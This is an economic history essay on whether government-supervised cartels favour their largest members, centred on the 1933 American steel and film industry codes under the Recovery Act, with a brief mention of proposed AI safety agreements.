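# Do government-supervised cartels favour their largest members? Evidence from the 1930s to AI safety agreements

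## How a supervised cartel works, and why large and small firms want different rules

A cartel is an agreement among competing firms on prices, output, capacity or terms of sale. Competition law forbids most cartels, so most operate in secret. But governments have permitted some, and have occasionally ordered whole industries into them, on the understanding that officials would monitor the members. Small firms in these supervised cartels have often complained that the largest members ran them for their own benefit. They complained loudly in the United States between 1933 and 1935, when the government approved binding codes for hundreds of industries. Proposals for governments to back safety agreements among the companies that build the most advanced AI systems now raise a similar worry.

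Firms that agree to charge more or produce less can earn close to a monopolist's profit at their customers' expense. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. But according to a guide to the law from the FTC, one of the American competition agencies, they allow no defence for plain agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. A company faces a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to ten years in prison. Other countries have converged on much the same position. When the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed competition authorities, all 38 jurisdictions that replied treated such cartels as illegal without proof of harm.

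Of those 38 jurisdictions, 22 allow no exemptions. Australia granted 163 between 2019 and 2023 and Japan 66, while Germany has a standing exemption for small and medium-sized firms. The usual justifications are that small firms need to cooperate to compete, that a service such as a rural bus network would otherwise disappear, or that an industry will collapse in a slump unless its members stop undercutting one another. No authority told the OECD that it had allowed a cartel for this last reason during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 1933 the American government accepted the slump argument for industry as a whole.

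### The Recovery Act of 1933

When Franklin Roosevelt became President in March 1933, about 13 million Americans, a quarter of the workforce, were unemployed. Many people in Washington blamed a spiral in which desperate businesses undersold one another, falling prices cut into profits and wages, and workers with less money bought less (VCU Libraries, *National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933*). On this view, price competition was making the Depression worse, and a pause in it would help.

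Congress provided the pause through the National Industrial Recovery Act, which Roosevelt signed on 16 June 1933 and which was to last two years. Under the Act (U.S. Congress, *An Act To encourage national industrial recovery*, 1933), a trade association drafted a "code of fair competition" for its industry and applied to the President for approval. A new agency, the National Recovery Administration, oversaw the drafting. The President could add conditions or grant exemptions before signing. The code then bound every firm in the trade, including those that had never joined the association. Federal courts could order a violator to stop, and each day of violation was a separate offence with a fine of up to $500. Conduct that complied with the code was exempt from the antitrust laws.

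The President could also impose a code on an industry that had none, if he found abuses there, and restrict imports that threatened to undermine a code. For the first year, if he found destructive price or wage cutting in an industry, he could require every business in it to hold a federal licence, and revoke licences for misconduct.

To protect small firms, Congress required the President to find that a code was not "designed to promote monopolies or to eliminate or oppress small enterprises" and would not operate to discriminate against them. This condition covered a code's effects as well as its purpose, but the Act did not define a small enterprise or set a test for discrimination. When an industry proposed its own code, the Act expressly guaranteed a hearing before approval only to people at other stages of the trade, such as suppliers and customers, and not to small competitors outside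 the association.

Industries and officials produced more than 540 codes. According to VCU Libraries' *National Industrial Recovery Act (1933)*, the codes variously fixed prices and wages, set production quotas and restricted entry. A code authority, usually drawn from the industry, administered each one. By March 1934 small firms were complaining enough that Roosevelt set up a Review Board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow to hear their complaints.

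The U.S. Supreme Court, in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), described in detail the code for the live poultry trade around New York City. The associations that sponsored the code represented about 90% of the industry, according to the government. The code set a 40-hour week, a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour, and a minimum number of workers for each slaughterhouse based on its volume of sales. An advisory committee, chosen by the associations and the members, shared the administration with a supervisor whom officials appointed with the committee's approval. The code also required wholesale buyers, such as butchers, to take a coop or half-coop as it came instead of choosing individual birds. The Schechters, who ran two slaughterhouse businesses in Brooklyn, were convicted on eighteen counts, ten of them for letting customers choose their chickens.

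On 27 May 1935, less than three weeks before the Act would have expired, the justices unanimously struck down the system of codes. One ground was that the Schechters sold their chickens locally, outside Congress's power over trade between states. The other ground bears more directly on supervised cartels. The justices held that the codes were laws, binding "those who assent and those who do not assent", and that Congress had let the President make them with almost no standards to guide him. The government had argued that industry representatives knew their own problems best. The Court answered that Congress could not turn trade associations into legislatures. The justices also found that the clause protecting small enterprises ruled out very few of the rules that a code's sponsors might propose and the President might accept. They did not inquire whether the codes had in fact hurt small firms.

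### Four ways in which common rules can favour large firms

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. He thought they most want the state to give them control over entry. An industry that wins a cash subsidy must share it with every newcomer the money attracts, whereas rules that keep newcomers out preserve the gains for existing firms. A later article in ProMarket points out that Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of evidence, and that the United States dismantled much of its regulation of airlines, trucking and other industries in the 1970s and early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that incumbents use the state to shut rivals out. Firms in the same industry also rarely all want the same rules. A rule that suits the market leader may ruin a firm a tenth of its size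 in at least four ways. The figures below are invented for illustration.

**Votes weighted by size.** An association can count votes by firm or by sales. If one company has 45% of an industry's sales, another has 15%, and eight small ones have 5% each, one vote per firm lets the small firms outvote the large ones 8 to 2. With votes in proportion to sales, as in the American steel code of 1933, the two large companies win 60 to 40, and the largest can block any change that needs a two-thirds majority by itself. Weighting is defensible because a rule about output matters more to a company with more output. But Stigler observed that small firms normally have more influence in politics than in the market, where a firm's weight is roughly its share of production, and voting by sales removes that advantage.

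**Price floors.** Suppose a famous soap sells for $1.00 a bar, and a little-known soap of the same quality finds buyers only at 90 cents. Each bar costs the small maker 80 cents, so it earns $100 a week by selling 1,000 bars. A code then forbids anyone to sell below $1.00. The small maker's margin doubles to 20 cents, so its profit rises if it keeps more than 500 of those sales. But at equal prices, shoppers have little reason to choose a name they don't know. If only 400 sales remain, the weekly profit falls to $80, and most of the lost customers have presumably gone to the famous brand. In one of Stigler's real examples, American regulators similarly did not let a new savings and loan company, a type of mortgage lender, offer depositors more than the prevailing local rate.

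A price floor can also protect small firms. If the large soap maker has lower costs and could sell at 75 cents, a floor of 90 cents helps keep a small maker with costs of 85 cents in business. Whether a floor favours large or small firms depends on which of them were discounting before the rule.

**Quotas based on past output.** An industry with too much capacity commonly sets each firm's quota according to its output in an earlier base year. Suppose a large firm made 800 units that year and a small one made 200, and the small firm has since opened a plant that can make 400. The code limits every firm to 75% of its old output, so the large firm may make 600 units and the small firm 150. If the new plant costs $4,000 a year whether or not it runs, that is about $27 a unit, compared with $10 at full use. The small firm was growing, but the quota freezes its share at 20%. A company with no output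 in the base year gets no quota unless the rules reserve some for it. A ban on new plant has much the same effect.

Politics can also favour small firms. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler thought small firms normally receive disproportionately large quotas when officials regulate an industry with many firms.

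**Fixed compliance costs.** Suppose record-keeping under a code costs every firm $50,000 a year, whatever its size. That is 0.5% of sales for a company selling $10 million, and 10% for one selling $500,000. If both had been earning 5% on sales, the large company keeps nine-tenths of its profit and the small one makes a loss. The poultry code required every member to keep full financial records and to report prices and volumes weekly, and this work was probably not proportionally smaller for a smaller business. By contrast, members normally paid the expenses of running the code itself according to their volume of trade.

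Why would a large firm support rules that cost it money too? Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when it pays. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors who take the market price as given. When the fringe's costs go up, the small firms produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. With its output held constant, the price increase works out as

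Δp = Δc / (1 + d/s),

where Δc is the extra cost per unit for the small firms, d is the quantity that customers stop buying for each dollar on the price, and s is the extra quantity the small firms would supply for each dollar. Imagine a rule that adds $2 a unit for the small firms and 50 cents for the leader. If d equals s, the price goes up by $1 and the leader is 50 cents a unit better off. If customers are much more sensitive, with d four times s, the price goes up by only 40 cents and the leader would have done better to oppose the rule.

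Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage contract that burdened small, labour-intensive firms more than it did the mechanised leaders. The example is relevant to 1933 because every code had to regulate hours and pay. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that, like wages, rise with output. A fixed cost, by contrast, does not change the cost of making one more unit, so a small firm that can afford it has no reason to cut production. It harms firms that cannot afford it, which close or never open.

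### What a small firm gains by staying outside

This would matter little if a small firm could decline to join. In a voluntary cartel, members restrict output to keep the price up, and a firm that stays out gets the higher price without restricting its own output. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, showed that when a cartel sets the price that other firms follow, all firms gain but outsiders gain disproportionately. Their model assumed that all firms had the same costs. Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, let firms differ in capacity. They found that if firms are patient enough, there is a stable cartel of the largest ones, while a sufficiently small firm belongs to no stable cartel. The outsiders price slightly below the cartel and produce at full capacity.

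Another invented example shows what compulsion changes. Four large firms and one small firm can each produce a unit for $9, and the small firm can expand its output to 150 units.

| Arrangement | Each large firm | The small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 250 units at $10, profit $250 | 100 units at $10, profit $100 |
| Voluntary cartel, small firm outside | 200 units at $12, profit $600 | 150 units at $11.90, profit $435 |
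| Compulsory code, all output cut by 20% | 200 units at $12, profit $600 | 80 units at $12, profit $240 |

If the cartel is voluntary, the small firm can stay outside it, take business from its larger rivals and more than quadruple its profit. Under the compulsory code it may not undercut them or expand, and it earns $240. That is $195 less than it would earn outside a voluntary cartel but $140 more than under open competition, so whether the code harms it depends on the comparison. The $240 assumes that the firm can sell its whole quota at the leaders' price. If it is the little-known brand and finds buyers for only 30 units, it earns $90, which is $10 less than under open competition.

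Large firms have their own reasons to prefer compulsion, because growing outsiders eventually drag down a cartel's price. The Recovery Act addressed most of the ways to avoid a code by binding firms that had not joined and giving the President power over imports and, for a time, over licences. But the National Recovery Administration had few staff to police the codes, and businesses often evaded them. A small firm that could not lawfully stay outside a code could still cheat, so the code's real burden depended partly on whether the firm was caught.

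### Control, harm and entry

Critics of supervised cartels tend to treat three claims as one: that large firms control the rules, that the cartel harms small firms, and that it keeps new firms out. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

Control depends on who drafted the rules, how the members voted, and what officials changed before approving them. Large firms can control the rules without harming small ones. For example, they may push through a high price floor that small firms welcome because it protects them too. Salop and Scheffman therefore treat the leader's profit and the injury to its rivals as separate conditions. In their model, small firms' profits can rise or fall, and in an industry protected from new entry, a rule that raises every firm's costs can also raise every firm's profits.

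Rules can also harm small firms when no large firm is in control. For example, an official might require a weekly report from every firm without considering what it would cost a business with three employees. Showing harm requires data on profits, market shares and closures, and an estimate of what these would have been without the rules. That estimate is hard to make for 1933 because firms of every size were already in trouble.

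Blocked entry is the easiest of the three to miss. Most of the firms it hurts do not exist yet, so they cannot complain and appear on no membership list. The small incumbents who do complain may be content with a quota that leaves newcomers nothing. The evidence has to come from counts of new firms and refused applications. Stigler reported that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely, and more than 5,000 applications a year were still coming in.

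## The American steel code of 1933

Roosevelt approved a code for the iron and steel industry on 19 August 1933, two months after signing the Recovery Act. In the Depression, the value of the industry's output had fallen from $4.1 billion in 1929 to $1.7 billion in 1931, and in late 1932 and early 1933 the mills ran at 15% of capacity or less. Nearly every company was losing money. By July 1933 the mills were back above 50% of capacity.

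The National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Iron and Steel Industry* (1933) sets out in detail who could vote, how companies had to price their steel, and what powers officials had. It applied to companies that made pig iron, steel ingots, and rolled or drawn products such as plates, rails, pipe and wire. The American Iron and Steel Institute, the industry's trade association, submitted the code on 15 July with the backing of companies that owned 90% of the country's capacity for pig iron and ingots. Members accepted an average working week of no more than 40 hours, a minimum wage that ran from 25 cents an hour in most of the South to 40 cents in Pittsburgh and Chicago, and a ban on employing anyone under 16. Apart from these labour rules, much of the code concerned prices.

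### Directors and votes

The Institute's board of directors ran the code. The code did not say how the Institute should choose its directors, and it reserved no seats for small companies. The directors' interpretation of the code was final. They could demand production and sales figures, send accountants to check a member's books, and declare new practices unfair by a three-quarters vote. They could delegate any of their powers to committees of steel executives. Time magazine reported that the board had 32 directors and that the Institute had elected Eugene Grace of Bethlehem Steel as president and Tom Girdler of Republic Steel as vice president. From then on, only a steel industry executive could head the Institute.

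Members voted mainly on amendments and on whether to end the code. Each had one vote for every $500,000 of products it had delivered to American customers in the previous calendar year, ignoring fractions, with a minimum of one vote. A company with domestic sales of $200 million had 400 votes, and one with $2 million had four. The minimum slightly favoured the smallest firms, since one with sales of $100,000 had a full vote.

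A majority of the directors had to propose any amendment to the code. Members holding at least 75% of all the votes then had to support it, so being absent had the same effect as voting no. Members holding 75% of all the votes also had to be present before a meeting could do any business.

These thresholds gave a veto to any company, or group of companies, with more than a quarter of the votes. If the members' sales added up to $1 billion, they would have roughly 2,000 votes, and an amendment would need 1,500. A company with 501 votes could block it, because all the others together would have only 1,499. The same company could stop a meeting by staying away. Two companies with 251 votes each could together do the same. Small companies could also combine to form a veto, but it would take 126 of them with sales of $2 million each.

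The directors calculated each company's votes from sales, and the code did not list them. U.S. Steel, by far the largest producer, made well over a quarter of the country's steel in this period, so it almost certainly had a veto of its own. Bethlehem was much smaller and would probably have needed allies to block a vote.

A veto could only block amendments to the code, and even U.S. Steel needed considerable support from other companies to pass an amendment. But the Institute had drafted the code, so a veto protected a text that the leading companies had already accepted. Small companies that disliked a rule had a harder task, because they had to persuade a majority of the directors to propose a change and then win over every company or bloc large enough to stop it.

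Companies that had not signed the code could not vote, although the code bound them as far as the Recovery Act allowed. Any producer could join by sending the Institute a letter of assent, so a small firm could easily get a vote, but one vote in 2,000 was unlikely to change much.

Large companies had more votes but also paid more of the costs, because the directors divided the expenses of running the code in proportion to votes. If these came to $200,000 a year and there were 2,000 votes, a company with sales of $200 million would pay $40,000 and one with sales of $2 million would pay $400, which is 0.02% of sales in both cases. Only a firm with sales too low to earn the one vote it had would pay a higher percentage. The assessment was therefore not much of a fixed compliance cost, though preparing the reports that the directors demanded may have been. When a member paid a penalty for undercutting,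 the money reduced what the innocent members owed, also in proportion to votes, so the largest of them received the biggest credit from a small rival's penalty.

### Filed prices

Within ten days of the code's approval, each member had to file a list of its "base prices" with the Institute's secretary, and it could not sell for less. Anyone could inspect the lists. A member could change a price only by filing a new list, which took effect at least ten days later. Each company therefore set its own minimum price, rather than following a single one for the industry, and on paper it could choose a low one.

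The ten-day delay made cutting prices much less attractive. Suppose a small mill files a cut of $2 a ton on 1 March, to take effect on 11 March. A large rival that sees the filing the same day can file the same cut for the same date. The small mill then earns $2 a ton less and wins no customers from that rival. If the rival takes three days to react, the small mill has a three-day lead. Without the code, the small mill could have quietly offered the discount to one buyer and won the order before its rivals noticed. But public prices could also help a small mill, because a large rival could no longer lawfully win its customers with secret discounts.

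The directors were a committee of competitors, and they could also challenge a member's price that they thought too low. On their own initiative or after a complaint from any member, they could demand the company's cost figures and decide whether its price was "unfair". If the company did not raise the price within ten days, the directors could set a new one themselves. The new price could not exceed another member's unchallenged price, so they could not invent a high floor. To overrule a price, they had only to send the President a notice of the decision with their reasons.

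A small mill also could not easily offset a high list price with other concessions. The code limited free credit to 30 days on most sales, and the discount for prompt payment to half of 1%. The directors approved uniform rates for "extras", the additions to the base price for particular specifications, and for deductions. Members could not provide free services, protect a buyer against a later fall in the market price, or supply better steel than the customer had ordered. A wholesaler who received a trade discount had to promise not to resell the steel for less than the mill could charge the same customer, unless the directors agreed.

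A member that broke the price rules owed $10 for every ton sold in violation. If it sold 1,000 tons at $1 a ton below its list price, it gave the customer a $1,000 discount and owed $10,000. Companies that signed the code agreed to this penalty by contract, and it came on top of any fine under the Recovery Act. The directors could waive it by a two-thirds vote if they judged the violation innocent. They could also permit a sale below the filed price, by a three-quarters vote, if they thought it served the industry's interests. A small company that wanted an exception had to ask a board on which its competitors might sit.

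### Basing points

With a few exceptions, such as heavy rails, the code required mills to quote a delivered price rather than a price at the mill gate that left transport to the customer. The minimum delivered price was the base price at a "basing point" plus the published rail freight from there to the customer, even if the steel was shipped from somewhere else.

Each product had its own list of basing points. Plates had Pittsburgh, Chicago, Gary, Birmingham, Coatesville and Sparrows Point, along with ports on the Gulf and Pacific coasts. Boiler tubes had only Pittsburgh. In an invented example that ignores local charges in Pittsburgh, the base price for boiler tubes there is $40 a ton, rail freight between Pittsburgh and Chicago costs $8 each way, and a mill in Chicago can deliver across town for $1.

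| Mill | Customer | Delivered price | Actual freight | Mill keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Chicago | $48 | $8 | $40 |
| Chicago | Chicago | $48 | $1 | $47 |
| Chicago | Pittsburgh | $40 | $8 | $32 |

The Chicago customer pays $48 whichever mill it chooses. When it buys locally, $7 of that price is for shipping that never took place, which economists call phantom freight. When the Chicago mill sells in Pittsburgh, it has to absorb the freight cost.

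A small mill in Chicago might be happy with this, since it earns $47 a ton on local sales, more than the Pittsburgh mill earns anywhere. But it cannot use its location to take local business from Pittsburgh by charging, say, $43. To offer that price in Chicago, it would have to file a base price of $35 in Pittsburgh, which would apply to all its customers. Its income on a sale in Pittsburgh would then fall to $27 a ton. Its rivals would also have ten days' notice of the new price.

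When a product had several basing points, a member filed prices for those at or nearest its own mills. At any other basing point, the code assigned it the lowest price that another member had filed there. A mill could therefore match the lowest price in a distant market but not undercut it. The rule helped companies of all sizes sell in distant markets if they could afford the freight, but it also protected each market's prices from outside competitors.

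Steel users also lost some savings on freight. However cheap delivery by barge or truck was, the mill could take no more off the rail-based price than the directors had approved. For plates, bars and structural shapes that a fabricator was preparing for a particular building, the mill calculated freight to the building site rather than to the fabricator's workshop. A fabricator next to a steel mill could therefore lose much of the benefit of its location.

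### The ban on new furnaces

The code did not assign quotas. The industry said overproduction would disappear once unfair practices ended, so output and sales did not need to be divided up. A small mill with idle equipment could expand if it found buyers at its filed price, whereas a quota based on past output would have frozen its market share. But the directors could introduce production controls later with the President's approval and without a vote of the members.

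The code restricted investment from the start. No member could begin building a new blast furnace or new capacity to make steel by the open-hearth or Bessemer process. The justification was that the industry should not add capacity until demand exceeded what it already had. Because about half of the industry's capacity was idle even after the recovery in July 1933, few companies can have been eager to build.

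The ban mattered more for the future. A small company that rolled sheets from steel it bought from a larger competitor could not build an open-hearth furnace to supply itself. Members could lift the ban only by amending the code, so a company with more than a quarter of the votes could keep it in place for as long as the code lasted, though the President could suspend it without the members' approval.

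The wording of the ban restricted the growth of existing small producers more clearly than it restricted entry by complete newcomers. The ban applied to members of the code, and the code extended its rules to other "members of the industry", defined as companies already operating a plant. Read literally, this meant that an investor with no steel plant could build one and would come under the code only when production started.

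### What officials could do

Hugh Johnson, the head of the National Recovery Administration, and one or two people he appointed could attend the directors' meetings. They could read the records, obtain any information the directors had, and make recommendations. The directors had to give these recommendations "due consideration", but the officials had no vote and could not block a decision. Johnson could not appoint anyone with interests "antagonistic" to those of the industry's members. This presumably excluded steel buyers, who had the strongest reason to question a price.

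The President had much more power. He could cancel or modify his approval of the code at any time, and production controls required his consent. The code began with a 90-day trial, during which officials were to observe whether it harmed competitors or customers, but it continued automatically after the trial unless the President acted. Cancelling the whole code was his strongest power, but doing so over a pricing complaint would have put its wage and hours rules at risk.

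K. M. Simpson, the deputy administrator who recommended approval, found that the code would not "eliminate or oppress small enterprises" or discriminate against them. The advisory boards for labour, industry and consumers had all approved the code, which suggests that opposition inside the government was limited. Even so, Simpson's finding is weak evidence that small companies were safe, because the Recovery Act required it and he largely repeated the Act's words. His letter to Johnson contained detailed estimates of wages, hours and jobs, but it gave no figures on small steel companies' costs, prices or chances of survival and did not mention the voting rule.

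### Did the code change anything?

Before the code took effect, Simpson had received protests against changes in the basing points, the price rules in general, and the directors' control over discounts for large orders and savings from cheaper transport. He replied that the protesters had "not satisfactorily established their objections". The industry answered that the code did not substantially change what companies already did.

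This was partly true. When Roosevelt later defended the basing-point system, he said the industry had used it for many years. If the code merely formalised existing practices, it can hardly have given the leading companies a new advantage.

But Simpson's own letter suggests that the code made an important difference by requiring steel companies to charge the prices they advertised. They had long published prices, but the industry conceded that under recent competition they had often failed to get them. Simpson expected the ban on concessions to make those prices hold and so raise profits substantially. He did not report which companies had been giving the discounts. Enforcement would have hurt small mills most if they had been relying on discounts to win orders, but it would have given them some protection if U.S. Steel had been discounting to keep its huge plants busy.

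According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's decision in *United States v. Weirton Steel Co* (1935), a case about workers' rights under the code, the government pleaded that the code had given steel companies "many valuable privileges and advantages not theretofore enjoyed by them". This was a litigant's claim, and it did not distinguish between large and small companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that little had changed.

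In February 1934 the Senate asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The Commission's *Practices of the steel industry under the Code* (1934), which reached the Senate on 19 March, described how the code and the companies acting as a group each limited a mill's freedom to set its own base price. The Commission also reported that base prices had gone up. Companies had raised their charges for extras as well, so base prices alone understated the increase. Pig iron became more expensive because the code had put it on basing points, which was a clear change from the old system.

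The Commission criticised "arbitrary" switching charges. These were fees for moving railway wagons within a city, which the code added to the price even when the customer was at the basing point. The Commission also examined how rail-based pricing affected buyers near navigable water, buyers who used trucks, and the barge and trucking businesses.

These findings are better evidence of harm to steel users than to small steelmakers. Higher prices help a small mill that keeps its customers, so showing that the code hurt small mills would require evidence that they lost orders once they could no longer discount. Some of the price increase may have reflected higher labour costs, since many members had raised wages by about 15% in July 1933.

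According to Hannon (2010), in *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board*, small manufacturers across many industries complained mainly that minimum prices under the codes reflected what larger companies charged. Many of them could compete only by charging less. The Review Board included steel in its first report, in May 1934, which concluded that the codes promoted monopoly and hurt small businesses.

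### The amendments of May 1934

Roosevelt approved changes to the steel code on 30 May 1934, ten days after the government published the Review Board's report. The revised code had many more basing points, which reduced phantom freight for customers near the new ones. Roosevelt said the economic emergency still required keeping the system, but that he wanted basing points eventually to coincide with all steel-producing areas. He also wanted "artificial transportation charges" to disappear from prices.

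The amendments are some evidence that supervision had an effect. Under the code, they needed a proposal from the directors and 75% of the votes, so U.S. Steel presumably accepted them. Perhaps its executives preferred a modified code to the risk that Roosevelt would cancel the original. Critics in the Senate and at the Federal Trade Commission had pressed for changes that small companies alone could not have forced through the Institute. But Roosevelt left the basing-point system in place.

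President Roosevelt told the Federal Trade Commission and the National Recovery Administration to study the basing point system jointly and report within six months. They produced separate reports, both dated 30 November 1934 (Federal Trade Commission, 1935; National Recovery Administration, *Operation of the basing point system in the iron and steel industry*, 1935). Six months later the Supreme Court struck down the codes, and the industry lost the legal backing for its price rules.

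Basing points outlived the code, and when Senator Burton Wheeler proposed to abolish them by law, the presidents of U.S. Steel and Bethlehem went to Washington to object. Time's *Steelman on Steel* reported that they contradicted each other about the likely consequences. Abolition would not necessarily have helped small producers, because a small mill with few customers nearby might not survive if it could no longer absorb freight costs to match prices elsewhere.

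## The American film code and the independent cinemas

Small firms appeared to do better under the film code than under the steel code, which gave them few votes and no reserved seats. Roosevelt approved the film code on 27 November 1933. It reserved half the voting seats on the code authority for people outside the largest companies, and it created local boards where the owner of a single cinema could bring a complaint against a big chain.

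### The majors and their cinemas

Eight companies, known as the majors, dominated American film. Bertrand, Evans and Blanchard estimated in *The Motion Picture Industry* (1941) that the majors made about 70% of the country's feature films and distributed virtually all the first-quality ones. The three wrote for a committee of members of Congress and federal officials that was investigating economic concentration, and two of them had helped administer the film code. Five of the majors (Paramount, Loew's, Fox, Warner Brothers and RKO) also owned cinemas. The other three majors (Universal, Columbia and United Artists) only made and distributed films.

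In 1940 the five ran about 16% of the cinemas in the United States, with about a quarter of the seats, but more than 80% of the first-run cinemas in the main cities. First-run cinemas showed films when they were new and charged the highest prices. Independents mostly showed them later and for less. They rented their films from companies that often owned a bigger cinema nearby, and because the films were under copyright, those companies could largely decide when and how an independent showed them.

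Independents objected most to two practices. One was block booking, in which a distributor rented out films as a group, at a price that depended partly on how many the cinema took. In the compulsory form, a cinema had to take a company's whole output for the season, typically 40 to 60 features, or get none. The owner usually signed before the studio had made most of the films, and had to pay for them even if he never showed them. Small producers suffered too, because the majors' blocks filled the screens. The majors said that block booking cut their selling costs and gave them a steady income to spend on better films. But when they rented films from one another for their own cinemas, they usually kept the right to choose which ones to take. In 1927 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Paramount's predecessor to stop block booking, but the federal courts had reversed the order.

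The other practice was clearance, the time a cinema had to wait for a film after an earlier run ended. Zoning determined which cinemas had to wait for which others. Motion Picture Daily (1934) reported that three cinemas in Norristown, Pennsylvania, had 42 days' clearance over the Broadway in nearby Bridgeport, and that the Broadway's owner wanted the wait cut to between 14 and 28 days. A cinema owner in New Jersey told the Review Board that he got films about ten weeks after they opened in New York.

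Some delay before cheaper cinemas could show a film was reasonable, since fewer people would pay full price in the city centre if they could see it for less the next day. The dispute was over how long the delay should last. First-run cinemas gained from a long delay, and so did distributors if it let them charge those cinemas more.

### Ten seats on the code authority

Sol Rosenblatt, a lawyer at the National Recovery Administration, oversaw the drafting of the code. In March 1934, Abram Myers, who spoke for independent cinema owners, told the Review Board that no independent owner had helped to draft the exhibitors' code that Rosenblatt presented to them, Motion Picture Daily reported. Myers thought the final code was designed to permit monopolies, but he welcomed Roosevelt's order approving it because the order contained safeguards against arbitrary use of the code authority's power.

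When Roosevelt approved the code, he also suspended some of its rules, which covered excessive pay and unfair methods of competing for actors, directors and other studio employees. Rosenblatt's (1934) *Report regarding investigation directed to be made by the President* described the inquiry that followed, which included a salary survey sent to about 2,000 people and firms. Officials could therefore stop a rule before it took effect, though this did not help independent cinemas.

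The code itself named the ten voting members of its code authority, which only two other codes did. The five affiliated seats went to the presidents of Fox, Loew's, RKO and Warner Brothers and a vice president of Paramount. The other five members were supposed to represent unaffiliated firms:

- R. H. Cochrane, a vice president of Universal
- W. R. Johnston, the head of a smaller studio
- Ed Kuykendall, president of a national association of cinema owners that included affiliated ones
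- Charles O'Reilly, president of a cinema owners' association in New York
- Nathan Yamins, an independent cinema owner

Cochrane presumably counted as unaffiliated because Universal had no large cinema chain, but Universal was still one of the eight majors. The Review Board concluded that only two of the ten members were "really independent". Cohen (2015), in *The Struggle to Fashion the NRA Code*, explains that the Board also excluded members who did most or all of their business with the majors through block booking. This was a strict test, because nearly every independent cinema depended on the majors for films. But the majors still held at least six of the ten votes by Cohen's own narrower count.

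Up to three government representatives could attend without a vote. Roosevelt offered one of these places to Abbott Lawrence Lowell, a former president of Harvard who had petitioned him to restrict block booking. Lowell refused. According to Time's *Lowell v. Block Booking*, he complained that the code gave the practice "a certain legal sanction".

### Four votes to two

Disputes went first to local boards appointed by the code authority. Thirty-one clearance and zoning boards set the maximum waiting times in each territory, and 31 grievance boards heard most other complaints. The code's text in The Film Daily (1934) describes the composition of the clearance boards, and Harrison's Reports (1933) describes that of the grievance boards.

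| Seats | Clearance and zoning board | Grievance board |
|---|---|---|
| Distributors | 1 with cinemas, 1 without | 1 with cinemas, 1 without |
| Affiliated cinemas | 1 first-run | 1 |
| Independent cinemas | 1 first-run, 2 later-run | 1 |
| Person from outside the industry | 1, voting only in a tie | 1 |

The Review Board predicted that independent later-run cinemas would lose by four votes to two. This fits the makeup of the clearance boards, although only two of their six regular members were certain to come from companies that both distributed films and owned cinemas, or from those companies' cinemas. The Board grouped members by their interests rather than by ownership. An independent first-run cinema also profited when its smaller neighbours had to wait for films, so its owner had reason to vote with the distributors and the affiliated cinema. The outsider voted only to break ties,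 so could not change a four-to-two result. On the grievance boards, independent cinemas of every kind shared a single seat.

Only cinema owners who had signed the entire code, normally within 45 days of its approval or of entering the business, could file a complaint. Those who lost could appeal to the code authority. An owner who objected to the majors' control of the authority therefore had to accept that control before filing a complaint. In May 1934 Motion Picture Daily reported that cinemas that had not signed still had to help pay for the code if they wanted its benefits.

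Before the code, the distributors ran 32 local boards of their own. In 1930 the U.S. Supreme Court held that they had used these boards to coerce people who bought cinemas. The code's boards at least included an outsider and gave independent cinemas some seats and a right of appeal.

### How the boards decided

Figures in the 1935 Film Daily Year Book imply that the grievance boards received about 1,050 complaints. More than half, 548, concerned price cutting, such as lotteries, prizes, coupons, two-for-one tickets or admission below the minimum in the cinema's contract with its distributor. The boards upheld 360 of the price-cutting complaints and dismissed 95, and the complainants withdrew another 86. The yearbook assumed that most withdrawals were settlements, and so reported that complainants had won relief in 82% of cases. Without that assumption the figure is 66%. The code authority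 had decided 55 appeals in these cases and upheld the local board in 52.

Although complainants usually won, the yearbook did not divide them into independents and majors. Independents and chains could complain about each other's coupons. The boards were in effect enforcing a price floor, which probably restricted later-run cinemas more than first-run ones, since a cinema with old films had little to offer except a cheap ticket. But small cinemas also used the rule against each other. The Omaha board's first decision stopped a cinema in one small Nebraska town from distributing merchants' coupons after a complaint from a cinema in another.

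Another 200 complaints concerned premature advertising, such as a later-run cinema announcing a film before the earlier run had finished. The boards upheld 151 of these. In one New York case, three Loew's cinemas won an order against a cinema belonging to a smaller chain.

Independents cared more about complaints that a chain was overbuying, meaning that it rented more films than it needed and left its rival short, and they won some of these cases. Variety (1934) reported that in Chicago's first such case, the board ordered a chain to release 46 films to the Annetta, a rival cinema in Cicero, Illinois. That month the New York board awarded Jacob Rogowsky, who ran a cinema in Port Chester, 22 films from the Skouras chain's allotment, although the chain had insisted that it needed all 303 films it had bought.

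At Rogowsky's hearing, the distributors' lawyers could argue about payment, and the code allowed a board to consider a distributor's lost revenue when making an award. A distributor could therefore lose an overbuying case without losing much money, because it still rented out the film. Complaints against the distributors themselves threatened them more directly. In Kansas City, Charles Esterly had recently opened a cinema and said that Paramount, Warner Brothers, Fox and Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, which Loew's owned, would not rent him films. The distributors replied that supplying him would endanger an established customer in the same neighbourhood. The board dismissed his complaint because he had not shown that he was short of films. A few cases cannot establish a pattern, but in this one the distributors openly defended an incumbent against an entrant.

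The clearance boards moved more slowly. On 24 May 1934 The Film Daily reported that the code authority had told the boards to stop work on local schedules temporarily. In Kansas City, independent owners had denounced the proposed waiting times, and one said the waits helped only the local Fox chain. But at a public hearing, two downtown first-run managers complained that the same plan protected them too little.

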